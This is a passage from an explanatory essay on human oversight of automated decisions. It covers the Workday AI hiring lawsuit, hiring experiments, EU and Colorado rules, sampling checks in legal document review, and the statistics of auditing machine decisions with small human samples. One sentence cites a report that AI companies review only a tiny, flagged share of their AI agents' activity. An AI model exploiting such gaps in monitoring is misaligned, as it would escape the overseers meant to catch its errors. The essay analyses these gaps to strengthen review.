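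Workday's main defence is that employers make the decisions. It told the court that its system can't reject anyone without the employer, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The judge has nevertheless accepted that Workday may be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). If recruiters never open low-ranked applications, the judge's description seems more accurate than Workday's.

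In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants over forty to join the age claim. Workday mentioned 1.1 billion rejected applications in its filings, a figure quoted in Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Workday objected to the potential size of the group, a kind of argument from volume. The judge answered that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. The figure counts applications rather than people and includes candidates whom recruiters considered properly, so it doesn't show how many applications went unread.

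In January 2026 Workday also argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, HR Dive reported. In June the judge let claims under California law proceed, although Workday had argued that this law did not cover out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026).

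More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim by November 2026, when Workday asked the judge to break up the group. It also opposed wider classes, which could include millions of people, for race, sex, age and disability claims. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It says that two companies built the three features at issue, that each customer chooses whether and how to use them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

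Workday has a point about its customers, since the same low score may end an application at one employer and make no difference at another. But applicants can't see whether software scored them, and someone suing alone would struggle to show a pattern. Even a large set of records can hide a pattern if nobody breaks the data down. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a public employment service, in which equal treatment overall masked disparities by age and salary.

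### AI interviews, human decisions

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a different way to divide the work. Their partner, the recruitment company PSG Global Solutions, received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The experimenters randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screening to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Afterwards everyone took a language and reasoning test. A recruiter then reviewed the interview and the test and made the decision, even when the AI had conducted the interview.

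Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, about ten more people per thousand. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Most of these increases came from the extra offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to stay at least a month. In the revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

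The recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. It covered more topics on average, and applicants gave it more of the kinds of answer that led to offers in human interviews. Fewer applicants reported gender discrimination, 3.30% compared with 5.98%. But 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7%.

Some of the extra offers could be the result of recruiters scoring AI-interviewed applicants more generously. They gave these applicants more medium scores and fewer low ones, and in the human group they were scoring interviews they had conducted themselves. The retention figures suggest that the extra hires were not worse, at least for the first month. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended, and said in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured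 jobs best.

This experiment is good evidence that a company can automate a laborious step and still have people decide. 131 recruiters evaluated the applicants, about 500 each on average. They took roughly twice as long to review an AI interview as one led by a person, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, so some of the time saved on interviewing went into reviewing. The experiment doesn't show whether the recruiters made better decisions than a machine would have, because no group had a machine decide.

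*Better Together* (2025) describes two further experiments with real vacancies. In both, recruiters who saw reports on AI interviews chose finalists who were more likely to pass the next interview. In one of the experiments, hiring managers did not know which recruiters had seen the reports, so enthusiasm for AI could not have influenced their judgement.

### AI recommendations, human decisions

In those experiments AI gave recruiters more information. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested what happens when AI tells people whom to pick. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and two Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. A participant who was paying attention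 therefore had to choose both qualified candidates from one group and one from the other.

The experimenters simulated the AI's recommendations, basing the moderate bias on tests of real language models. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager:

| Candidates the AI favoured | Chance of choosing both White candidates |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% |
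| Neither group | 49% |
| White, moderately | 75% |
| White only | 90% |
| Non-White, moderately | 25% |
| Non-White only | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants chose White candidates about as often as it recommended them. When it recommended only one group, they followed it slightly less closely. Even people who called the recommendations poor or unimportant were sometimes strongly influenced by them. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to shift some choices by about 13 percentage points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

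The participants were not professional recruiters, and in 15% of the original trials they chose the unqualified candidate, which suggests some were not reading closely. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants could reasonably use the AI to break a tie. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would follow an AI that preferred clearly worse candidates.

A recruiter at the end of the process is a weak safeguard against bias, because any one shortlist is defensible and the bias becomes visible only when someone compares many of them. In an article for Brookings, the experimenters argue that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short for this reason. Employers could make bias easier to catch by having recruiters record their own choices before they see the AI's, and by comparing selection rates between groups every month.

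### The applicants nobody interviewed

An employer has the same selective labels problem with rejected applicants as a bank has with declined payments. If the software wrongly ranks a good applicant 400th, the employer's records won't show the mistake.

Li and colleagues studied this problem using 88,666 applications for consulting, finance and data jobs at one company between 2016 and 2019. Recruiters interviewed about one in 20 applicants, and about one in ten interviews led to a hire. The researchers compared the recruiters' choices with those of two algorithms.

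One algorithm, a conventional model, learned from past outcomes and picked the applicants most likely to be hired. A second added a bonus for uncertainty. In an invented example, applicants A and B each have an estimated 10% chance of being hired. The company has interviewed thousands of people like A, so the plausible range is 9% to 11%. It has interviewed only 20 people like B, so the range is 2% to 25%. The second algorithm compares the tops of the ranges and picks B. If people like B do well, the company has found a new source of good candidates. If they do badly, the range narrows and the bonus shrinks.

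| | Interviewees who would be hired | Interviewees who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm with uncertainty bonus | 27% | 24.3% |

The algorithm that explored produced five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the conventional algorithm, but still far more than the recruiters did. It also increased diversity without a quota.

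The hire rates for the algorithms are estimates, because recruiters had never interviewed many of the people the algorithms picked. The researchers inferred these applicants' chances from similar people who did get an interview. They also used the company's random assignment of applicants to screeners. Some screeners were stricter than others, so whether a borderline applicant got an interview depended partly on luck. The strict screeners' picks did no better than the lenient screeners' picks, which suggests that recruiters were not good at spotting talent.

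This is stronger support for automating résumé screening than any count of applications, but the researchers ran the algorithms on old records rather than in a working recruitment department. They also counted an applicant as good if the company hired them, so the algorithm will learn any odd tastes the interviewers have. Job ratings gave similar results, but were available for only a few of the people hired.

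An employer that doesn't want to build such an algorithm could add an eleventh interview for each opening and give it to a rejected applicant drawn at random. The interviewers should not know which candidate had been rejected, or they may rate that person lower. If five of 100 such interviews ended in an offer, the company would estimate that about 5% of the people it rejects are good enough to hire.

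Employers have little incentive to find out whether the software rejects good applicants, because one good hire fills the vacancy however many others they missed. Applicants may have more to lose, because a fault in software used by thousands of employers could keep the same person out of job after job, while a recruiter with an unusual prejudice keeps them out of only one.

### When the law counts a person as involved

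Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. The law's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the person has explicitly consented, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if another law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

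The word "solely" seems to encourage the sort of nominal review that Cigna's doctors carried out, but European regulators' guidance requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated a score and a bank refused the loan, so SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, people would be left unprotected when one company calculates the score and another uses it.

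Workday's defence in California depends on a similar division. The SCHUFA case was about credit, but its reasoning should also apply to a ranking that determines which applications a recruiter opens. The European Data Protection Board, where national privacy regulators coordinate, plans a joint action on recruitment in 2027. Regulators could use it to ask employers how often anyone opens a low-ranked application.

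The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, Article 14 will require that the people overseeing such software can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. The article doesn't require anyone to read each application.

Under rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted in November 2026, a score or ranking is presumed to have influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or during that decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes an example from the rules in which a manager interviews every candidate, studies their work and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, while a manager who hires the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything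 else cannot.

The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who made the decision analysed substantial other information and had enough time, expertise and authority to do so. Evidence that the employer has departed from the software's output also counts. This comes closer to testing whether a person really reviewed the application than the state laws on health insurance do. An employer could still stage an occasional disagreement with the software, so how often the employer disagrees and why matter more than a single example.

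The presumption least helps applicants whose scores nobody looked at. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, an August draft also covered software that screens what the decision-maker sees. People whose applications rank too low for anyone to open need that protection most.

Businesses object to the rules. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption in an October draft went beyond the law, and asked for at least a year to prepare. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and employers get 60 days to correct a violation.

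Where the law applies, a rejected applicant must receive an explanation of the software's role within 30 days and can ask for a human review, which must be done without AI. The employer has 45 days to complete the review, and someone else may well have the job by then.

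## Legal document review checked by samples

Lawyers in American lawsuits also use software to decide which documents no one will read. Unlike an employer who leaves job applications unread, they may have to defend the result to an opponent and a judge. Since 2012, courts have accepted the practice on the understanding that someone checks the software's work, usually by reading a random sample of the documents it set aside.

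### The duty to hand over documents

Before a civil trial, each side can demand documents from the other that bear on the dispute, a stage called discovery. A company accused of fixing prices may have to search the email of dozens of employees and hand over whatever is relevant, including messages that damage its own case. It can hold back privileged documents, such as its lawyers' advice. A lawyer must certify that the response is based on a reasonable inquiry, and under the federal rules an incomplete response counts as a failure to respond. But the rules limit the search to what is proportionate to the case, so neither side has to find every relevant document.

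Ordinary business produces the volume, which was a problem even when documents were kept on paper. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, quotes a judge who marvelled in 1972 at 17 million pages weighing 87 tons. In a more recent case it cites, dealing with 322,524 electronic documents cost about $792,000, or $2.45 each. At that price a million documents would cost almost $2.5 million, which may be worth paying in a dispute over billions but not in one over $500,000.

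Technology-assisted review reduces the number of documents lawyers have to read. In the original version, lawyers label a batch of documents as relevant or irrelevant. A model learns which patterns of language go with each label and scores all the other documents. The lawyers also label a separate batch, not used for training, and compare their labels with the model's predictions. If too many differ, they label more documents and train the model again. They then read the documents with high scores and set the rest aside unread. In a later version, the model keeps learning while the lawyers work and can move the documents most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue.

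### How well people find documents

Many lawyers believed that the safest method was to have a person read everything. Two studies did much to undermine their confidence in people.

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested keyword searching on about 350,000 pages from a legal case. Skilled paralegals searched until they were satisfied that they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, which may explain their confidence, since they saw few irrelevant documents and none of the relevant ones they had missed. Salton (1986), a computer scientist, replied that broader searches would have found more relevant documents but also brought up more irrelevant ones. Nobody in the experiment relied on reading the whole collection, so the results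 are evidence about keyword searching and misplaced confidence, and only indirectly about full reading.

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, made a more direct comparison. They used data from a 2009 exercise organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron for documents that answered mock legal requests. To score the teams, the organisers had law students and professional reviewers read a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. Teams could appeal against the readers' labels, and a senior lawyer decided the appeals. Grossman and Cormack used the final labels to score both the teams and the original readers, and estimated how the readers would have scored on the whole collection.

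| Average over five requests | Assisted review | People reading everything (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Precision | 84.7% | 31.7% |
| Share of the collection that people read | 1.9% | 100% |

The difference in precision was statistically significant, but the difference in recall was not. Results varied widely between requests. Law students found 80% of the relevant documents for one request, compared with 67% for the assisted team. Professional reviewers found only 25% for another request.

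The readers' low precision is less damning than it looks, because so few documents were relevant. For one request, the published figures imply that only about 2,500 of the 836,165 documents were relevant. The students wrongly selected only about 4% of the irrelevant documents, but there were so many of these that the students' precision was 5%.

Professional reviewers sometimes miss documents that are clearly relevant. One reviewer looking for documents about the destruction of evidence passed over an email that said "I'll be shredding 'till 11am". Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that reviewers had missed on two requests, and judged 65% of the misses to be errors on any reasonable reading of the request and only 4% to be debatable.

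The study's obvious weakness is that Grossman and Cormack chose two of the 11 teams because they thought those two were most likely to show that assisted review could beat manual review, and Cormack had worked on one of them. They disclose the selection, and the significant differences remain significant after a statistical correction for it. The study is therefore good evidence that a skilled team with software can do at least as well as people reading everything, but poor evidence about the average team. It also doesn't support removing people altogether, because Cormack's team spent 118 hours on four requests and a person looked at every document the team selected.

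### What the courts asked for in return

In February 2012 Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, wrote the first judicial opinion approving computer-assisted review. He ruled in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012), a suit by five women against the advertising group Publicis, that the method was acceptable "in appropriate cases". Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Judge Approves Predictive Coding Technology for eDiscovery* lists the vast amount to review as only one of his five reasons. The others were that the parties had agreed to use the technique, the alternatives were worse, the cost had to be proportionate, and the defendant had proposed a transparent process.

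The approved process began with a random sample of 2,399 documents and continued with seven rounds of training, according to Decover's *Generative AI*. The defendant had to show the plaintiffs the documents it used to start the training and, at the end, check a random sample of the discarded documents. The plaintiffs objected that the technology lacked accepted standards of reliability, but a district judge upheld Peck's orders that April. By 2015 Peck called it settled law that courts would let a party use the method on its own documents.

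A 2018 order in an antitrust case against chicken producers, Gilbert's *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), sets out the check in much more detail. Grossman helped to write it as special master, an expert whom the judge had appointed to help settle disputes over documents. When a party that has used software thinks its search is finished, it draws three random samples:

- 500 documents it has identified as relevant;
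- 500 that a person read and marked as irrelevant;
- 2,000 that the software set aside unread.

A lawyer who knows the case then labels all 3,000, without knowing which pile a document came from or how anyone labelled it before. The party estimates its recall and gives the other side the results and any relevant, non-privileged documents found in the sample. The order describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review but does not set it as a threshold, because it also matters whether the missed documents contain anything new and important. If the two sides can't agree that the search is complete, the special master decides, and either side can go to the judge.

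A party whose lawyers read everything faces the same test, with 2,500 documents drawn from the pile they marked as irrelevant. The order therefore contains no presumption that human reviewers are accurate.

### Reading 1,500 of 900,000

Suppose a company finds 36,000 relevant documents and its software discards another 900,000 unread. A lawyer reads 1,500 of the discarded documents, drawn at random, and 15 turn out to be relevant. That is 1%, a figure lawyers call the elusion rate. The company can then estimate its recall:

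1. If 1% of the 900,000 are relevant, it missed about 9,000.
2. The collection therefore contained about 36,000 + 9,000 = 45,000 relevant documents.
3. Recall is 36,000 ÷ 45,000, or 80%.

Another sample might have contained ten relevant documents or 20. Allowing for this variation, the 95% range for the elusion rate is about 0.56% to 1.64%, which means between 5,000 and 14,800 missed documents and recall between roughly 71% and 88%. At two minutes a document, the lawyer needs 50 hours to read the sample, compared with 30,000 hours for the whole pile.

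An elusion rate of 1% does not imply recall of 99%. If the company had found only 3,000 relevant documents and missed the same 9,000, the elusion rate would still be 1% but recall would be 25%. A limit on elusion alone is therefore a weak safeguard. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the parties in another case, *James v. Cerebras*, agreed that they expected no more than 3% of the discarded documents to be relevant. In the original example, 3% would mean 27,000 missed documents and recall of 57%.

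A sample is also unlikely to contain the one document that would decide the case. If a single incriminating email is among the 900,000 documents, the lawyer has a one in 600 chance of reading it.

The most serious gap comes earlier, because parties often use keywords to shrink the collection before the software processes it, and the chicken order's test does not check this step. If the keywords kept 60% of the relevant documents and the review then found 80% of those, the other side would receive 48% of the relevant documents, but the estimate from the sample would still be 80%. Blair and Maron's result suggests that 60% could be too high. A party could close this gap by also sampling the documents that the keywords excluded.

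### An opponent with a reason to object

Sampling works better here than it would in most of the earlier cases, because the opponent wants the missing documents and has lawyers to argue for them. Some of those documents may also turn up in other people's files, which would expose a poor search, and a judge can order the company to search again. Meanwhile, the collection stays the same, and anyone who opens a discarded document can see what it says, whereas a bank can't tell from a declined payment whether the customer was honest.

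But the party that discarded the documents also labels the sample, and it benefits from a narrow view of relevance. If its lawyer labels five of the 15 relevant documents irrelevant, estimated recall rises from 80% to 86%. Under the chicken order, the other side receives the newly found documents labeled relevant but has no right to see those labeled irrelevant.

Honest lawyers disagree about relevance too. In the Enron exercise, the senior lawyer counted automatic warnings about full mailboxes as relevant to the destruction of documents, because they asked staff to delete messages. Grossman and Cormack accept that a reasonable reviewer might have disagreed. They also cite an experiment in which pairs of professional searchers agreed on only 42% to 49% of the documents that at least one of them considered relevant. Perfect recall may therefore be impossible to achieve or even to measure.

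A sampling order doesn't end such arguments. Six months after the order in the chicken case, the plaintiffs complained that three producers had withheld many email attachments as irrelevant. The judge refused to make the producers hand them over, according to Justia's *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018).

### When a language model makes the final call

With generative AI, lawyers write a prompt describing what counts as relevant, and a language model labels each document. Ahmadia and colleagues regard this as the old method with new technology. Lawyers still test the model against documents that people have labelled without seeing its answers, and they revise the prompt until the two sets of labels agree well enough. The article cites a 2024 study by the software company Relativity in which human reviewers found about 55% of the relevant documents and generative AI found 96%.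 Relativity sells a tool of this kind and employs three of the article's five authors, so a court would have good reason to want a sample from its own case too.

LinkedIn used that tool in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case brought by its paying subscribers. It narrowed the collection with 25 keyword searches, used the AI to determine which of the remaining 204,444 documents were relevant, and had people check samples of the results. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026), now a lawyer in private practice, calls the July 2026 ruling the first by a federal court to accept generative AI for the final decision on relevance. The plaintiffs had not objected to that use, but they wanted LinkedIn to disclose its elusion estimate, its error rates and the number of people checking the AI.

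The judge refused because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency. Courts have good reason to be wary of such requests, since a party could run up costs by asking endless questions about its opponent's search. But a sample result takes little effort to share once it exists, and without it the plaintiffs have to find a gap in documents they have never seen. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only the party holding the discarded documents can measure elusion. The ruling keeps the software and sampling from Peck's 2012 bargain but gives up much of the transparency.

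Other rulings have been more demanding. The day after the LinkedIn ruling, the same federal court ordered disclosure of a sample of the irrelevant documents used to train an older type of model in *FTC v. Uber*. The other side had specifically challenged the tool's results, according to DISCO, which sells document-review software. Such a sample lets an opponent check how the lawyers separated relevant documents from irrelevant ones. In December 2025, Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review in a case against Meta. It accepted AI as a help to human reviewers under rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle such a complex case.

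The parties in *James v. Cerebras* went further than any of these courts required. They agreed to disclose their prompts, report any change within three business days and share details of how they validated the results. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* notes that the LinkedIn plaintiffs had asked for nearly the same information. The Cerebras parties had included these disclosures in their agreement on handling electronic documents, while the LinkedIn agreement required each side to disclose only that it was using such software.

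## What a human sample can and cannot show

A lawyer can judge 900,000 discarded documents by reading 1,500 of them because the reliability of a random sample depends on how many cases are in it, and hardly at all on how many are left out. An organisation that can't read every case can therefore usually read enough cases to estimate how often its machine is wrong, though finding very rare errors is much harder.

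### How many cases to read

Suppose that a share p of all decisions are wrong, and that a person reads n decisions drawn at random. Each has a chance of 1 − p of being right, so the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain at least one error about 95% of the time. Someone who reads 300 decisions and finds nothing wrong can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%, because at any higher rate a clean sample would turn up less than once in 20 tries. For other sample sizes, the bound after n clean cases is about 3/n. (The 3 comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05, which gives n × p ≈ 3 when p is small.)

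At a given error rate, the total number of decisions makes very little difference to the chance that a random sample of 300 includes an error. If an office makes 3,000 decisions and 30 are wrong, the chance is 95.8%. With ten million decisions and the same error rate, it is 95.1%.

The total does matter for the harm that a clean sample leaves possible. At ten million cases a day, an error rate of 1% means 100,000 errors a day. Rarer errors will usually not appear in a small sample at all:

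| Frequency of the error | Chance of seeing one in 300 cases | In 3,000 cases | In 30,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

At two minutes a case, reading 300 cases takes ten hours and reading 30,000 takes 1,000 hours. At $25 an hour, the larger sample costs $25,000. A large bank could easily spend that once but might not want to spend it every day.

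When the sample does contain errors, the 95% margin around the estimated rate is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If 15 of 300 decisions are wrong, the estimate is 5%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many cases.

### Flagged cases, unflagged cases and appeals

These formulas apply only to the cases the sample came from. In the invented example at the start, a system flagged 20,000 of a million cases, and 40% of the flagged cases were bad. It let through the other 980,000, including 2,000 bad cases that it missed. Reading 300 of the flagged cases would put precision at about 40%, give or take 5.5 points.

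Reading 300 of the cases the system let through would reveal 0.6 misses on average, and more than half the time it would reveal none. A sample with no misses would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 1%, or 9,800 misses among all the cases let through. The system's recall would then be only 45%, instead of the true 80%. Measuring recall therefore takes much more reading than measuring precision, and an organisation that reads only flagged cases can't measure recall at all. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies have people read a tiny share of their AI agents' activity, chosen from flagged cases.

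Some organisations run several models or prompts and have people read the cases on which they disagree. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested what this would miss. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight set-ups. All eight agreed on about three-quarters of the questions. For 191 of those, roughly one in five, human coders had chosen a different topic. Some of the 191 labels may be defensible, since topics overlap, but nobody would look at them if people read only the disputed questions. Leaving out the disputed questions also raised the main set-up's measured accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels. A rule based on the model's confidence was no more dependable. At the same threshold, it would have sent people from 0.9% to 41.0% of the questions, depending on the set-up.

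Appeals are a biased sample because the people affected choose the cases. Suppose people appeal ten decisions in 100 and win eight of the appeals. The error rate could be anywhere from 8%, if the other 90 decisions were all right, to 98%, if they were all wrong. The appeals alone can't narrow that range. Reports from users have the same weakness. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that the image-sharing platform Pinterest found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the amount of rule-breaking content people saw. One reason is that some users don't report content they went looking for.

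### Reading more of the risky cases

When bad cases are rare, most of a random sample is harmless, so a reviewer learns little from reading it. An organisation can review more of the risky cases and still get an unbiased estimate, as long as it knows each case's chance of selection and corrects for it.

Suppose a risk score divides a million cases into 50,000 risky ones and 950,000 ordinary ones, and people read 500 from each group. They find 50 bad cases among the risky ones and one among the ordinary ones. Each risky case in the sample stands for 100 cases and each ordinary one for 1,900, so the estimated total is 50 × 100 + 1 × 1,900 = 6,900 bad cases, or 0.69%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 5.1%. A plain random sample of 1,000 would contain about seven bad cases, compared with 51 here.

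The estimate's weakness is that more than a quarter of it comes from a single bad case in the ordinary group. If the readers had found none there, the total would have been 5,000, and if they had found two, it would have been 8,800. Reading even fewer ordinary cases would make the estimate more sensitive to chance, and reading none would hide the misses in that group again.

Pinterest uses a finer version of this method every day. A post's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the company's safety software, plus a small constant that keeps low-scoring posts eligible. The company then weights each post by the inverse of its chance of selection. Over a year of daily runs, samples that used the risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score narrowed the margin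 of error by about 46%. Using the score's fourth power, which concentrates the sample far more heavily on risky posts, made the margin almost three times as wide as using the score itself.

An AI model labels most of Pinterest's sample. The company draws between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day for each policy, and reading 100,000 posts at two minutes each would take more than 400 full-time readers. Pinterest keeps this model separate from the software that removes posts, and people label a random part of the sample to check the model. These steps make the measurement less likely to repeat the moderation system's mistakes, but outsiders can't check the results because Pinterest keeps the actual levels confidential.

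### Correcting the machine with a small sample

Often a machine has labelled every case and people have labelled a few hundred or a few thousand. Relying on the machine alone would build its mistakes into the result, while relying on people alone would waste the machine's labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to use both. To estimate a share, the formula is

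corrected share = machine's share of all cases − (machine's share of the sample − people's share of the sample).

Suppose a machine marks 4% of all outputs as bad. In a random sample, people mark 6% as bad and the machine marks 4.5%. The machine's rate is 1.5 points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all outputs is 4% + 1.5% = 5.5%.

The people's figure of 6% is also a valid estimate, but less precise. The machine marked 4.5% of the sample but only 4% of all outputs, so the sample probably has a slightly higher share of bad outputs than the full set. The formula adjusts for that.

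The gain depends on how often people and the machine disagree. Suppose people mark 120 of 2,000 sampled outputs as bad, the machine marks 90, and both mark 80 of the same ones, so they disagree on 50. The corrected estimate is then 5.5%, give or take 0.7 points, while the people's labels alone give 6%, give or take one point. People would have to read about 4,500 outputs to get the smaller margin without the machine. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning such samples. The number of human labels needed falls by R², the share of the variation in human labels that the machine's labels account for, which is about 57% here.

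*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor machine labels make the method's estimate less precise but not invalid. *PPI++* (2023), a later version of the method, sets how much weight to give the machine's labels and can use only the human ones if the machine's are useless. But people must draw the sample at random and label it well, and the machine must not have been trained on the same labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that survey statisticians already used this formula as the "difference estimator".

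Many recent uses involve an AI judge, a model that grades or compares AI models' outputs. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search engines, where people label individual documents but the score covers a whole page of results. It also tests the adapted method in a live experiment. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an invented example in which a student tests whether a plain-writing mode improves an AI tool's feedback. The AI judge favors long answers, so it finds no improvement. The student then labels 15 random outputs from each version without knowing which version produced them, and the corrected result shows that the mode helps. The example illustrates how the correction works but doesn't show how often such a small sample would be enough.

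A correction based on human labels of one model's answers may not work for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) scores judges by adding the share of right answers they accept to the share of wrong answers they reject, then subtracting one, so a perfect judge scores 1 and one no better than chance scores 0. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 when grading one model's answers and 0.18 when grading another's. Using human labels from one model to correct the judge's results for both can save money, but in one of Fiedler's comparisons it led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. People need to label some outputs from each model to find out whether sharing labels is safe.

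### Readers who make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that readers recognise every bad case. If a reader notices only half of the errors, an error rate of 2% looks like 1%. The bound from a clean sample of 300 therefore doubles to about 2%, or 200,000 errors a day in a system that handles ten million cases a day. For a clean sample of n cases, the bound is 3/(n × the share of errors the reader notices). This formula still assumes that the reader has some chance of noticing every kind of error, because a larger sample won't reveal a kind that readers always overlook.

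Readers' false alarms matter most when bad cases are rare. Dobi and colleagues consider a policy that 0.1% of content violates and a labeller who catches 90% of the violations but also wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless content. The measured rate is then 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. If the organisation knows both of the labeller's error rates, it can correct the result:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of violations caught − false-alarm rate).

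Pinterest estimates the two rates by having people label part of the sample. When its figures suddenly rise, it also has experts review the posts that contributed most to the rise before it accepts the rise as real.

### Planting known errors

A seeded test plants known errors among the cases and measures what share of them readers notice. Cigna could have run one with plainly wrong denials. Seeding is especially useful when errors are rare. If one case in 10,000 is bad, a random sample would need about a million cases to include 100 bad ones, while a tester can plant 100 in an afternoon. But a seeded test doesn't show how many bad cases there are, so an organisation also needs a random sample.

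Airports run such tests all day. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer spots it. Officers get immediate feedback, which they almost never get with real threats. The added images also make threats seem more common, which helps because people miss a larger share of threats when they are rare. At many airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum score to retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

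Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that officers at one European airport caught 88% of the false threats. The researchers asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images. After the researchers corrected for having included extra missed images, 34% looked unrealistic, for instance because a gun passed through the heel of a shoe or lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those on bags. If officers recognise some threats as fakes, 88% overstates how many real weapons they would catch. They might also learn to look for signs of a fake instead of looking for weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, since about two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

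Clinical laboratories use blind samples for a similar purpose. An outside body sends a specimen whose contents it knows, disguised as an ordinary patient's, because the technicians might take more care than usual if they could tell it was a test.

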